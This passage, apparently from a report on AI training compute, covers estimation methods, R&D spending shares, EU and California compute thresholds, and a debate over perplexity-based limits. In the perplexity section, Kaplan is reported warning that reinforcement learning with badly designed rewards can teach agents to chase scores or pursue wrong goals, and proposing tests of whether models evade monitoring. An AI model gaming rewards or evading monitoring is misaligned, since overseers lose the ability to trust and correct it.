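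Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores cannot show whether compute predicts performance. A plot of scores against compute would show a close relationship, but only because the analyst assumed that relationship when calculating the compute. The estimates also cannot show differences in efficiency between models, because the method assumes there are none. Epoch AI tells users to leave models with these estimates out of such analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that users can identify them.

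### How large have the misses been?

Developers seldom release figures that test an estimate directly, but several partial checks are possible.

- **GPT-4.** Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up Inflection reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for its model Inflection-2 and said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. If the newer model used at least as much as the older one, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, about 20% more than the estimate. Inflection may itself have been guessing about GPT-4.
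- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet.** Epoch AI inferred 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3, $20–50 million buys 1.2–3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate may be 1.2 to 3 times too high.
- **GPT-4o.** Epoch AI's estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov's reconstruction implies 1.8 × 10²⁶, almost five times as much. At least one of them is badly wrong.
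- **Grok 3 and Grok 4.** Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. If Grok 4's pretraining was as large as Grok 3's whole run, an equal number of FLOP for RL would bring it to 9 × 10²⁶. Either the equal bars in xAI's chart measured something other than FLOP, or Grok 4's pretraining was smaller, or one of the estimates is off.

Even a regulator's worked example can fail a simple check. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100 GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, this model would have had to read

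6.5 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 108 trillion, three times as many as any other model in the annex. If it read 36 trillion, the highest number among the others, the estimate is three times too high. The chips may have been much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the GPU-hours may include other work, such as running a larger model as a teacher.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, adds that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

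Epoch AI had estimated that training Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A year of fourfold growth, the low end of the industry trend, would bring that to 6 × 10²⁶, which is at least six times too high for most of the 2026 models. Nesov replied in the same thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶, so his own estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5 remains untested.

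### What a company's chips can show

Outsiders know more about companies' total computing capacity than about individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because it is unclear how much of Google's capacity DeepMind uses.

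Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had from its electrical capacity, which OpenAI disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided this capacity among Nvidia's chips in proportion to their sales, then used the power each server needs to calculate the number of chips. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares the result with a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending. The two methods gave 1.74 and 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, but for a year earlier the spending method gave about 30% more than the power method.

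The evidence about Anthropic is less consistent. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

These estimates set a ceiling on the size of a run. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development (R&D). If that half of its year-end fleet had worked on a single run for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the run would have taken

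870,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

so a claim that OpenAI had trained a 10²⁸ FLOP model by then would be hard to believe. A run with a tenth of those chips would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁶, and nothing in the fleet's size shows which of the two is closer to what OpenAI did. The gap is even wider for Anthropic. At the same utilisation, its fleet could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Outsiders who judged Claude's training compute by Anthropic's access to chips could therefore easily have guessed far too high.

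### The work before the final run

Most of a company's research computing does not go into the models it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final training runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
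| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Spending beyond the final training runs paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Including it would bring the total to about 10 times the cost of the final runs for OpenAI, 4 times for MiniMax and 8 times for Z.ai.

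MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, revealed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They did not report the cost of final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

At 25% utilisation on an H800 and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining costs about $2.2 million. The calculation matches each spending period with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for the work before the release. To allow for uncertainty, it was repeated 50,000 times with different utilisations, prices and, where the developer had disclosed too little, amounts of compute.

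An outside estimate can depend heavily on one uncertain figure. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final training runs, but its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D spending falls to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. The estimated share for Z.ai is probably too high, because its reported R&D spending leaves out hardware that it owns.

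Utilisation during RL is also uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 10% and 3.2%, so the same amount of RL is about three times as expensive under the appendix's estimate. This matters little for a model with a short RL stage, but for a model like Composer 1.5 it could change the share of spending several-fold.

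Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for

0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.904 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

of the FLOP. A final run with a large RL stage could shift the figure back the other way.

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

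### Models that help to train other models

Synthetic data also makes it hard to tell which compute to count, because outsiders may not know that a second model was involved. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Amodei later said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis had been right, a full count of the compute needed to produce Sonnet would include Opus, which Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure would miss.

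Epoch AI's main compute figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model, but Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Someone who uses only the main column for an agent built on another company's model could miss much of the training that made it an agent.

### What the law counts

Two laws now impose duties on developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, from September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

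The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any existing weights the developer built on. Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests, for synthetic data that anyone can download, and for research that contributed only knowledge.

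*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says that California's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications. The threshold includes both integer and floating-point operations, so 8-bit integer work like AlphaZero's self-play would count. Orrick's summary of the definition does not mention synthetic data.

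The table applies both rules to an imaginary agent.

| Part of the work | FLOP | EU systemic-risk threshold | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model from another company | 5 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| RL, updates | 3 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| RL, generating rollouts | 1 × 10²⁵ | Counts under the general rule | Probably counts |
| Private synthetic data from a larger model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Counts, even discarded samples | Unclear |
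| Training that larger model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Does not count | Unclear |
| Experiments and failed runs | 5 × 10²⁶ | Mostly does not count | Unclear |

The EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If California counts only the original training and RL, the total there is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the state's threshold. Adding the synthetic data would push the model over it. All the work together comes to 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

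Neither rule would have covered most of the earlier agents. The Commission gives a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

The Commission asks developers to estimate their total training compute to within 30% and to document their assumptions. Outsiders can rarely be that accurate, and even the estimates Epoch AI labels most reliable may be off by a factor of 3.

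### Why developers keep the numbers secret

Developers mostly cite competition as their reason for withholding details. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's explanation that the details redacted from METR's report on Anthropic were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster. This argument is about safety as well as commercial interest, since Anthropic worries about the pace of progress.

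Competition is a better reason to hide methods than to hide total compute. Competitors can't tell from a single FLOP figure which algorithm worked, although they might learn from a detailed breakdown that devoting a lot of compute to RL is worthwhile. McCandlish accepted that disclosing even a rough limit harmed a developer's competitive position, but judged that the public's need to know mattered more.

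McCandlish argues for disclosure because wrong estimates lead to wrong policies. If recent gains came largely from better algorithms, as he says, progress could speed up without larger training runs, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

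The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN argues that proposals to monitor large computing clusters become much weaker if a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP. About 16,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a small fraction of the largest developers' fleets, could perform that many operations in three months at 35% utilisation.

### Could perplexity replace compute?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a different yardstick for limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. OpenAI measures it on text from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training.

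The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to monitor AI systems. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds.

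Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs, so a developer that trains more efficiently cannot stay under the limit just by using fewer operations. But as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it covers only pretraining. Scores also depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

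Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with figures on Claude's pretraining. He also used OpenAI's numbers to show how much RL can change while perplexity stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison, which uses an index of overall ability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
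| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal perplexity, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would lead them to use more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He preferred combining ability tests after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies.

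Kaplan's objection is strong for language-model agents, since RL turns a text predictor into a capable agent. But Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity, and his proposal includes other measurements, so they disagree mainly about how much weight perplexity should have. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves open which monitoring milestone developers must reach and who would verify it.

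The new figures do help to test some outside guesses. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same perplexity, which supports Nesov's assumption that GPT-4o and o3 share a pretrained base. They cannot reveal how much compute that base took. A typical scaling law for log-perplexity L is

L = E + (a ÷ C)^α

where a and α are fitted constants and E is the lowest value that any model could reach, which nobody knows. Suppose α is 0.15 and algorithms stay the same. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 21 times as much compute if E is 0.50, and about 310 times as much if E is 0.65.

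### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider could reconstruct the compute behind an agent from a short list of facts:

- The base model, who trained it, and its active parameters. For networks that process images, the FLOP per forward pass is more useful than the parameter count.
- The number of tokens in pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning, with the context length at each stage.
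- For RL, the number of rollouts, their average length in tokens or environment steps, and how many times the system trained on each.
- The number of agents in the population, and any other networks that ran during training, such as teachers, critics, graders or a simulated world.
- The amount of private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and the model that wrote it.
- The chip type, the number of chips (stating whether a "chip" means a core, a chip or a board), the hours used at each stage, the number format and the utilisation.
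- Whether the total includes restarts, failed runs and experiments.
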